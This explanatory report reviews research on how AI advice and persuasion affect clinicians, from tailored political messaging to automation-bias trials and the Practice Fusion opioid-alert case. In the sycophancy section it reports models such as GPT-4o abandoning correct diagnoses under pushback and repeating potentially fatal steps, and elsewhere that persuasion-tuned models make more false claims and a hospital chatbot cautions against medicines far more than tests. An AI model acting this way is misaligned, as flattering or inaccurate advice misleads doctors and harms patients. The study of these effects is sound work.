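The conversation itself may explain more, because even a generic chatbot can adapt to what a participant says. Once a participant objects that a policy would cost too much, any competent model can talk about cost. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing people's views in advance, when they are about to reveal many of them anyway. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reasonably suggested that tailoring might help more over several turns than in one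 message, since a model can keep adapting as it learns. Adaptation during the conversation may be part of why talking to GPT-4.5 moved people 52% more than reading a 200-word message from it, but the experiment didn't separate this from the other advantages of a conversation, such as its length.

Tailoring may also add little when a model's generic message is already good. In the second donation study, tailoring earned more likes for posts by ordinary people but made no clear difference to posts by GPT-4.5, whose generic posts were already more popular than anything the humans wrote. In a compatible result from *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), people were evenly split between AI and human ads aimed at their personality, but 59.1% preferred the AI ads when both used general techniques such as appeals to authority.

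Finally, researchers use the word "persuasive" for different outcomes: how convincing people rate an ad, whether they change their opinion, and whether they spend money. The donation studies show that these measures can give different results even within one experiment, so ratings are weak evidence of what people will do.

### More persuasive, less accurate

The methods that persuaded people more than tailoring did usually made the models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims overall to be more accurate than not. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also 12.5 points less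 accurate overall than the older, less persuasive one.

The researchers estimated that a system with all the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points. Under those settings, models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the whole study. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

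The inaccuracies don't seem to make the conversations more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, but among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more convincing. The most likely explanation is that people are persuaded by the amount of apparent evidence, and that models make more mistakes when pushed to produce more of it. In one exception to the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness, training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate without making the models less persuasive.

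Accuracy scores also miss omissions, such as the stomach trouble that Adams's chatbot left out.

### Do these results apply to experts?

*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* argues against applying effect sizes from debates and political experiments to health. The paper is about medical information in general. There are further reasons for caution with experts, some suggesting that the effects would be larger and others that they would be smaller.

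If models persuade by supplying facts, a cardiologist who already knows most of the facts about a heart drug should be harder to persuade than a voter who has never thought about the issue, and should catch more of the models' mistakes. But doctors learn to change their minds when they see good evidence, and many of their questions fall outside their own specialty. Strong opinions may also offer some protection, but the debate experiment can't settle this. On the most divisive topics, GPT-4 with personal facts had an estimated 64.2% higher odds of persuading people than humans did, but the margin of error was very wide and the difference was not statistically significant.

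The setting is also different. Participants in these studies were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot. A doctor doesn't need to be paid to consult a clinical tool because she already has a question, but she may read one answer and leave. She also has reason to think that the tool is meant to help her, while a debater knows that the opponent isn't. Her decision affects a patient, whereas moving a slider on a political survey has no such consequences. Experiments on clinicians are therefore a better guide than any adjustment to these figures.

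A more basic problem is that these experiments and the theory involve different kinds of tailoring. The public experiments mostly tested whether a persuader could choose better arguments for a particular person. The company with ready and cautious doctors gained by adjusting how accurate its recommendations were for each type, without clever wording or a personality test. A small benefit from tailored arguments therefore doesn't show that a sender would gain as little from controlling how much each person learns.

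Even a small average effect could be worth paying for. Suppose, for illustration, that tailoring raised every doctor's belief in a drug by 0.43 percentage points, and that doctors' beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. About one doctor in 230 would then cross her decision threshold. The company in the earlier advertising example needed to change only one decision in 5,000 to break even.

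## How far do AI systems move the judgement of clinicians and other experts?

AI advice clearly changes what doctors decide, but the size of the effect varies between experiments, and few were designed to study persuasion. Many test whether doctors accept wrong advice, while others measure how far doctors change their judgement when they all get the same, untailored advice. A doctor who copies a chatbot's mistake hasn't been persuaded by anyone, because nobody intended the mistake. But the more readily she copies it, the more influence someone who controlled the chatbot's answers would have over her.

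### Accepting wrong advice

Wrong suggestions from a computer can mislead even radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, where radiologists use real tools with different error rates.

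Doctors trained to evaluate AI critically can still be swayed by it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

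Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. They ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 29 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of this gap reflects the loss of good advice and not the harm done by bad advice. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests warning cues as a remedy.)

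A study led from Columbia University and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 seems to show much stronger resistance to wrong AI advice. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports that 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs with the help of an AI system that was right about 79% of the time. The AI raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong answers barely lowered their accuracy. Members of the public, who had the easier task of telling melanomas from harmless moles, lost up to 21 points when the AI was wrong. Medical students given the physicians' task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

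The lead author, Orson Xu, explained the difference in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. An expert can check an explanation against what she knows, he said, but for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

This may be true, but the physicians' results are weak evidence for it. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaces a wrong answer with a different wrong answer from the AI gets the same score as if they had ignored the AI. The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right, but this could also describe a doctor who didn't recognise the harder conditions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription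 decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) summarises a different dermatology study, in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice.

The Columbia study also compared physicians who made their own diagnosis first with physicians who saw the AI's suggestion from the start. Among those who received explanations written by a language model, seeing the AI's suggestion first raised the proportion who were deferential by 19 percentage points. The study divided its physicians among eight conditions, so this is a difference of only three or four people. After both rounds, the order made no clear difference to overall accuracy.

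### Ignoring good advice

Doctors also reject advice that would have helped them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through fictional cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access to it could have gained far more than they did.

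Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of a bacterial infection and decided on treatment, then did both again after receiving one more piece of information. Some got the result of a urine dipstick test, which they use routinely, and others got an equally accurate AI prediction. The physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI prediction than to the dipstick result, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI prediction.

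In the Bayesian persuasion model, doctors who give too little weight to evidence are harder to exploit. But the physicians' scepticism also led to unnecessary caution. The dipstick test is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one. A negative result divides the odds of infection by about three, while a positive result roughly doubles them. The physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They gave positive AI predictions about the right weight and negative ones too little, so they prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick result.

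Some of the physicians saw an AI prediction together with a dipstick result that the AI had already taken into account. The researchers told them about the overlap, but they still reacted almost as if they had two independent pieces of evidence. A company might also exploit this mistake by sending doctors the same trial result in an ad and again in a chatbot's answer, even if the doctors were sceptical of both.

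The Danish doctors and the radiologists may have reacted so differently because the radiologists had just watched the AI make ten correct suggestions in a row, while the Danish doctors were judging a hypothetical tool that many said they didn't understand. If so, doctors who have used a chatbot successfully for months may be less sceptical of it than the Danish results suggest.

Doctors may also resist AI more in a busy clinic than in an experiment. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists saw patients who had first talked to a chatbot called PreA. A computer did little better than chance at identifying these patients from the specialists' notes, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between patients who had used PreA and those who had not. This is evidence against specialists copying the chatbot wholesale,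 although comparing notes could miss an influence on a few decisions.

### Do explanations and citations make advice more persuasive?

An explanation of AI advice should help a doctor tell good advice from bad, but it could also make any advice more convincing. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors saw some cases without advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI recommendation, and some with an AI recommendation and a list of the patient details that had most affected it.

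The AI's recommendation shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with doses chosen without advice. With an explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour, so the explanation didn't increase the AI's influence. The doctors' opinions of the explanations also didn't predict how closely they followed the advice, which is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask doctors what influences them. Because there was no agreed right dose, the experiment couldn't establish whether the AI's influence helped.

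Other experiments found that explanations help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. But GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered briefly, so better answers may account for much of the 7.2 points. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were also more accurate with explained predictions than with predictions alone, and the more experienced dermatologists benefited at least as much as the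 others.

Zewe reports for MIT, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that physicians in the Columbia study, by contrast, did best when they got only a prediction. They did 8.1 points better than physicians who got a language model's explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. The format of the explanation probably matters, because a list of influential patient details gives an intensive-care doctor little to check, whereas a radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan.

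In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians specialising in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

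How the physicians responded depended heavily on what they thought of the sources.

| When the physician and CORA disagreed | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician adopted its answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| CORA was wrong: physician kept her own right answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

These figures don't prove that supportive citations changed physicians' answers, because Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign good and bad citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously. The fall from 92% to 35% is also based on only 48 decisions. Still, careful experts are supposed to check sources, and here checking often failed to protect physicians when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. A persuader who selects true evidence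 would deliberately supply such sources.

### Advice that leans one way

In most of these experiments, the AI's errors were not biased in any particular direction. A sponsor would want them all to favour its product, as Practice Fusion's opioid alerts did. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made hospital clinicians in 13 US states less accurate. A much larger experiment tested one-sided advice on real patients, but the advice had no sponsor and was not shown to the doctors.

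The chatbot experiment by Chen and colleagues, *Directional AI Advice*, ran for a month in the summer of 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. The researchers randomly chose 117 of the hospital's 179 outpatient physicians. Half the patients who booked online with these physicians received a link to the chatbot, typically about a day before the visit. The other 62 physicians saw no patients with access, which allowed the researchers to check whether the 117 also changed how they treated patients without it. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits.

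Patients who used the chatbot mostly described symptoms and asked what was wrong. They mentioned medicines in only 11.4% of their messages and tests in 8.5%. The chatbot brought up each of them in nearly 60% of its replies, but it handled medicines very differently from tests.

| What the chatbot mentioned | Share of mentions with a caution | Share recommended without any caution |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 90.8% | 3.8% |
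| Antibiotics | 87.6% | 7.8% |
| Diagnostic tests | 3.3% | 94.5% |

Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to developers' fear of legal liability. A company that recommends a harmful drug may face a lawsuit, while the cost of an unnecessary test falls on the patient or the health system. The researchers sent the same opening messages to six widely used models. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time, but they recommended medicines without caution between 10% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers argue that medical evidence alone can't explain such a wide range. Some of the range, however, comes from how they classified the replies, since they counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommendations.

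Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and increased the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. These are averages over all patients who received the link, but patients used the chatbot before only 17% of those visits. If the link made no difference to patients who didn't use the chatbot, then among those who did, the share of visits with a prescription fell by about 27 points and the share with a test rose by about 16.

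The physicians' beliefs about medicine probably didn't change much. They treated patients without access no differently during the experiment, and the effect on their practice disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. The effect was also concentrated among physicians who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and was largely absent among those who believed patients should strictly follow orders. The simplest explanation is that physicians went along with what each patient wanted. In the Bayesian persuasion model, a sender has to change the doctor's belief to change her decision. Here advice changed decisions through the patient, so a doctor's scepticism about AI may not be enough to stop it from influencing her practice.

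Chen and colleagues don't claim that patients were better or worse off. The hospital's physicians may have been overprescribing, in which case fewer prescriptions would be an improvement, but some of the prescriptions no longer written may have been necessary. Total spending didn't clearly change. Patients were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, perhaps because they felt better or because they felt less need for a follow-up.

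### When the model agrees with the doctor

Sycophancy amounts to tailoring that no sponsor intends, because two doctors who describe the same patient but suspect different diseases may get different answers.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight AI models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model listed possible diagnoses on its own, then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. Compared with working alone, the models were 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the right diagnosis when the clinician had listed it, and 5.4 points less likely when the clinician had missed it. Some of the improvement must be copying, since the clinician's list gave the models the right answer.

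The models copied harmful advice too. In the misleading version of each case, the clinician also proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might take. GPT-4o, released in 2024, repeated 78% of the steps that expert reviewers had rated as potentially fatal, while a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

Lopez and colleagues then had the clinician argue with the model about its chosen diagnosis. A good adviser would give way only when the clinician was right, but several models responded in much the same way whether the clinician was right or wrong.

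| Model | Gave up a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one | Gave up a right diagnosis when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead but also harder to correct. When the model agrees with a doctor, she can't tell from that alone whether it changed its answer because her argument was good or would have agreed with anything.

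AI models also defer to some clinicians more than others. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 308 exam-style questions, changing only the description of the person suggesting an answer. Claude Sonnet 5, the newest Anthropic model tested, switched to the suggested answer 3.5% of the time when it came from a medical student and 14.4% of the time when it came from a specialist. Telling the models that a physician had been right in all nine previous cases made them much more likely to agree. All three models followed physicians from the United States more often than those from the other four countries in the test.

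Explanations had a larger effect than seniority. GPT-4o corrected 58% of its errors when a medical student gave the right answer with a valid explanation, but only 36% when a specialist gave the right answer without one. Models also abandoned about 30% of their initially correct answers when researchers gave them plausible arguments for wrong ones.

A doctor may mistake a model's repetition of her own opinion for independent evidence. Suppose Dr Adams is choosing between two diagnoses and thinks the first is 60% likely. She asks a model that picks the right one 80% of the time when it works alone. If it independently chooses the first diagnosis, she should raise her probability to 86%. But if it agrees with whatever she suggests, its answer gives her no new evidence and she should stay at 60%. The Danish doctors' mistake with overlapping evidence suggests that many doctors wouldn't make this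 correction, even if they knew it was needed.

Lopez et al. and Zhu et al. tested models, not clinicians, so they can't show how often a sycophantic answer leads to worse care. Sycophancy also differs from sponsored persuasion in that a drug company wants doctors with different beliefs to make the same choice, while a sycophantic model pushes each doctor further in the direction she was already leaning.

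### Judges, lawyers and financial professionals

There is less evidence about other professions. Chen and colleagues cite work by Choi and colleagues on legal workers and by Bertomeu and colleagues on financial analysts, but as research on AI tools that assist experts. Whether a tool helps a lawyer is a separate question from whether someone could use it to steer her. Huang and colleagues cite Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of judges and computer-generated risk scores as part of their evidence that experts often don't get the full benefit of AI, because they either disagree with its output or misuse it. That would make judges more like the sceptical Danish doctors than like the radiologists.

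Other legal research makes the AI the judge. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), AI advocates of varying skill argue opposite sides of 15 appeal cases on which human judges had disagreed, and another model decides who wins. The experiment measures how much the outcome depends on the advocate's skill. It does not directly test human judges, but it matters if they start to consult such models, because a skilled advocate could then influence a judge by persuading the model.

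Applying the medical results to a courtroom would be risky. A judge normally hears from two sides that want opposite outcomes, and each has a reason to point out what the other has omitted. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a drug hears from one source, with no opponent to point out an omitted side effect such as stomach trouble.

### What is missing is a test of tailoring

None of these experiments tested a system that inferred what a clinician believed and then chose a message to change it. Qazi and colleagues planted the same errors for every physician in a group. The Sichuan chatbot adapted its advice to the patient's symptoms but had no information about the doctor's opinions. Lopez and colleagues varied the clinician's beliefs but measured the effect on the model. So the evidence that AI advice changes experts' decisions is good, but it doesn't show that tailoring the advice to the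 expert's beliefs would change them further.

Doctors varied widely in how they responded to identical advice, which suggests that tailoring the advice could make it more persuasive, but the differences were hard to predict. Huang and colleagues linked their survey to administrative records and found that the doctors who ignored the AI worked in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing was similar to everyone else's. In the intensive-care experiment, neither enthusiasm for AI nor years of experience reliably predicted who would follow its advice. A company with years of prescribing data might therefore know which drugs a doctor favours but not how she will react to a chatbot.

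Xu and colleagues suggest using such differences to protect doctors. They propose that a system learn which users tend to defer to it and ask those users to think further, or get a second human opinion, before committing to a diagnosis. They haven't tested this, and a less scrupulous sender could use the same knowledge to find the doctors who are easiest to mislead.

Most of the experiments on errors also used false answers, whereas Adams and Brook received answers that were true but incomplete. Researchers could test tailored persuasion directly by giving doctors a fictional patient and accurate facts about a drug. One group would receive facts chosen at random, another would receive facts chosen to answer each doctor's own doubts, and the researchers would compare how many doctors in each group prescribed the drug. A third group that received all the facts would show how many of those prescriptions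 depended on what the other two groups hadn't seen.

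## What happens when a drug company's interests enter the advice?

From July 2016 until spring 2019, doctors across the United States used patient-record software with a pain alert that an opioid manufacturer had paid for and helped design. The software company, Practice Fusion, later admitted this to federal prosecutors, and two business-school researchers measured how the doctors' prescribing changed. The alert followed fixed rules, so two doctors with the same patient would have seen the same alert whatever they believed about opioids. The case is therefore evidence about covert influence that was not tailored to the doctor.

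### How Purdue bought a pain alert

Practice Fusion gave its software to medical practices for free and earned part of its income by selling drug companies alerts inside the software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes Practice Fusion's dealings with a "Pharma Co. X". The prosecutor refused to identify that company, according to Courthouse News, but Brouwer (2020) reported that it was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. The Department of Justice also named Purdue as the payer in its case against Purdue.

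When talks began in late 2013, the two companies discussed a tool to help doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse. They didn't build it. By early 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered it software that could "influence provider behavior". The sales pitch identified two groups of patients to target. One was people who had never taken opioids, and the other was people on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release drugs but also less profitable for Purdue. (Extended-release opioids, also called long-acting, enter the bloodstream slowly and work for longer.)

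Practice Fusion forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in additional revenue. An employee told colleagues to keep the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person. Another wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study".

Under the contract, which took effect in March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products. But notes from the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs, followed by the word "APPROPRIATELY".

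### What the doctor saw

The finished programme had three alerts.

1. The software encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the software suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient.
3. If the patient had scored four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, the software told the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments.

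The menu listed nine options in alphabetical order, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. The sixth was "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". Purdue's marketing staff had asked for the reference to extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs, approved it. Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it already had 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so the menu didn't need to mention OxyContin.

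The menu left out what a doctor most needed to know to choose between the options, though none of the options was false. In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and to start with immediate-release drugs if they did use opioids. Staff at both companies had read this guideline while designing the alert. The menu still offered extended-release opioids on equal terms with the other options, even for a patient with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid. The companies took the other treatments from an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and added opioids to the list, but ignored the article's warning that extended-release opioids carry a higher risk of overdose or addiction.

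Practice Fusion's users didn't know the rule or the sponsor, so they couldn't discount the message as the doctor in the Bayesian persuasion model does. A Practice Fusion employee described the alert as "a non branded effort". It looked like ordinary decision support, which doctors expect to be impartial, so those who would have been wary of a Purdue sales representative had no reason to distrust its menu.

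In December 2016 Practice Fusion presented its first results to Purdue. In less than five months the alert had appeared during 21 million visits to 97,000 clinicians, and prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The presentation also showed that 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest share among the five groups of painkillers compared. These patients may have had worse pain to begin with, but the result gave little medical reason to promote the drugs. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it continued for more than two years, and the alert appeared about 230 million times in all.

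### What the $145 million covered

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The criminal part, a $25.4 million fine and the forfeiture of nearly $1 million, concerned only the pain alert. The remaining $118.6 million settled civil claims, including allegations that drug companies had paid for thirteen other alerts designed to raise their sales, and that Practice Fusion had obtained federal certification for software that didn't meet the requirements. Practice Fusion admitted the facts about the pain alert, but no court ruled on the other claims.

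Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with taking kickbacks and conspiring to do so, but agreed not to pursue the charges if it met certain conditions. The company had to publish documents about the scheme and have an independent body approve any future sponsored alert. The government and the company later resolved a dispute over whether it had kept to the agreement, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont announced in *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

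According to its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Practice Fusion failed to disclose the scheme even after prosecutors had formally demanded documents about Purdue. Other sponsored alerts could therefore exist without the public knowing.

### Did the alert change prescribing?

Clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't, but this proves little about the alert's effect, because it appeared when patients were in pain. In *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, Li and Zhou (2025) made a better comparison by tracking about 57,000 doctors' prescriptions from 2013 to 2021 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Of those doctors, 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion before the alert existed. The others worked in the same areas and specialties but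 used different software.

| Long-acting opioid claims per doctor per year | Before the alert (2013–2015) | While it ran (2016–2018) | Afterwards (2019–2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Both groups prescribed less over time as regulators tightened the rules on opioids, but Practice Fusion users cut back more slowly, so they started out prescribing less than the other doctors and ended up prescribing more. Li and Zhou used a *difference-in-differences* design, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. After adjusting for patients' characteristics and local trends, they found that Practice Fusion users made 5.9% more long-acting opioid claims while the alert was running than if they had followed the other doctors' trend. In 2019–2021 the difference was 11.6%.

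Practice Fusion users did not similarly increase their prescriptions for short-acting opioids, antibiotics or antipsychotics, so they hadn't simply become busier or more willing to prescribe in general.

The 5.9% amounts to about 0.8 extra Medicare claims per doctor per year. Practice Fusion's own figures imply that the average clinician saw the alert during more than 200 visits in its first five months, so it must have changed only a tiny share of decisions. Even so, Li and Zhou estimate that the extra prescriptions by these 5,401 doctors cost Medicare about $2 million a year, roughly twice what Purdue paid for the whole programme. Some of Medicare's extra spending went to other manufacturers.

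### Why did the difference outlast the alert?

The gap between the two groups widened while the alert was running, then levelled off after Practice Fusion removed it. Li and Zhou explain this with a model in which the alert affects a doctor in two ways. It raises the odds she gives to an opioid being right for the patient in front of her, and each year of exposure also raises the odds she starts from with later patients. She prescribes when

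q × γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γₖ × δ ≥ c₁ / c₂.

Here q is her original prior, expressed as odds, and δ is the immediate effect of seeing an alert. Each γ is the lasting effect of one past year of alerts. c₁ is the loss from wrongly prescribing the drug, and c₂ is the loss from wrongly withholding it.

Suppose a doctor thinks both mistakes are equally bad, so she prescribes when the odds reach 1. She starts at 40%, or odds of 0.67. If an alert raises the odds by 20% and each past year of alerts raises them by 15%, the odds are 0.80 in the first year, 0.92 in the second and 1.06 in the third, when she begins to prescribe. After the alert is removed, she loses the 20% but keeps the effect of all three years, so her odds are 1.01 and she continues to prescribe.

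Li and Zhou used a machine-learning method to estimate that 54% of the effect in 2016–2018 was of this lasting kind. That figure is probably too high. The method treats growth in the effect after 2016 as habit, but the alert ran for only half of 2016, so the effect would have grown in 2017 even without habit.

The difference may also have persisted because some patients who started on these drugs became dependent and kept asking for them. Li and Zhou give several reasons to doubt that this was the main cause. Practice Fusion users gave long-acting opioids to more patients than expected (2.8% more while the alert ran and 4.3% more afterwards), but the amount per patient didn't clearly change. The difference also remained, at 15.3%, among doctors who changed their main workplace after 2019 and so would have had many new patients. It was 13.9% among the much smaller group who moved to another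 city, though that estimate is imprecise. In private insurance data, spending on Purdue's products by first-time users rose more in areas with more Practice Fusion doctors.

So the doctors themselves probably changed, but it's less clear that their beliefs did. An earlier version of the study, *Can AI Distort Human Capital?* (Li and Zhou, 2024), acknowledges that the data would look the same if doctors had become less worried about overdoses, or more confident that they could manage patients on opioids. So the alert may have lowered doctors' decision thresholds instead of raising their priors, and nobody surveyed the doctors to find out which.

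The main estimates are the same in both versions, but the later one no longer describes the alert as AI. The journal *Management Science* has since accepted the study under the title *The Impact of Manipulated Clinical Decision Support Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*.

### Doctors who knew that Purdue was paying

Some doctors had accepted meals, fees or other benefits directly from Purdue. Their number peaked at nearly 4,000 in 2014 and fell to one by 2019. Li and Zhou report that these doctors' long-acting opioid claims were about 43% lower in 2019–2021 than in 2013–2015, relative to other doctors' claims, though an exact conversion from their logarithmic estimate gives about 35%. In the 2024 version of the paper, Li and Zhou concluded that influence lasts only when the doctor is unaware of it.

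The comparison doesn't establish that, because the two groups have different starting points. Li and Zhou compare Practice Fusion users' later prescribing with a period before the alert existed, but they compare the paid doctors' later prescribing with a period when Purdue was already paying many of them. The paid doctors could have cut back a lot and still prescribed more than they would have if Purdue had never approached them. Drug companies also target heavy prescribers, who had the most room to cut back when the lawsuits and new rules arrived. The 2025 version uses the comparison more modestly, as evidence that payments from Purdue don't explain the behaviour of Practice Fusion users.

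Li and Zhou have other evidence that awareness helps. They divided states by how often people searched Google for "Practice Fusion" in 2020 and 2021, after the settlement became public. The lasting effect was about 9% in the states with more searches and 22% in the others. This is suggestive, but many of those searches may have come from people trying to log in to the software, and national search interest didn't jump when the settlement was announced. State limits on opioid prescriptions made little difference to the effect.

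### Which doctors were less affected?

Experience with the drugs seems to have protected doctors from the alert's influence. Doctors with no long-acting opioid claims in 2015 made about 18% more claims than expected while the alert ran, but the estimated effect falls to zero for those with about three claims that year. Li and Zhou suggest that experienced prescribers relied on their own judgement and knew more about the risks. Experience may not explain the whole pattern, however, because doctors who prescribed none could only increase, and heavy prescribers everywhere were cutting back.

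Doctors with older patients were also less affected. Their claims rose by 2.3%, compared with 9.9% for doctors with younger patients. They may have worried more about side effects in frail people. Both findings suggest that a company could gain by tailoring such an alert, for example by showing it only to doctors with little experience of the drug. Practice Fusion's contract called for targeting by prescribing record, with "awareness messages" aimed at clinicians who prescribed immediate-release opioids or common anti-inflammatory painkillers, but the alert itself was not targeted this way.

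### How far can the study be trusted?

The doctors chose their own software, so the result depends on the assumption that, without the alert, both groups' prescribing would have followed the same trend. The data cover only three years before the alert, which isn't much to judge a trend by. Li and Zhou found that their result stays significant at the usual 5% level if the groups' trends diverged after 2016 by up to three-quarters of the largest year-to-year divergence seen beforehand. If they diverged by the full amount, the result is significant only at the looser 10% level.

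The study also identifies who used Practice Fusion, but not who saw or followed the alert. Its "afterwards" period includes the first months of 2019, when the alert was still running, although the difference persisted through 2021. The study doesn't show how many of the extra prescriptions were harmful. Areas with more Practice Fusion doctors had more Medicare patients in treatment for opioid addiction in 2020 and 2021, which Li and Zhou rightly call a correlation. Medicare began covering that treatment only in 2020, so there is no earlier period to compare.

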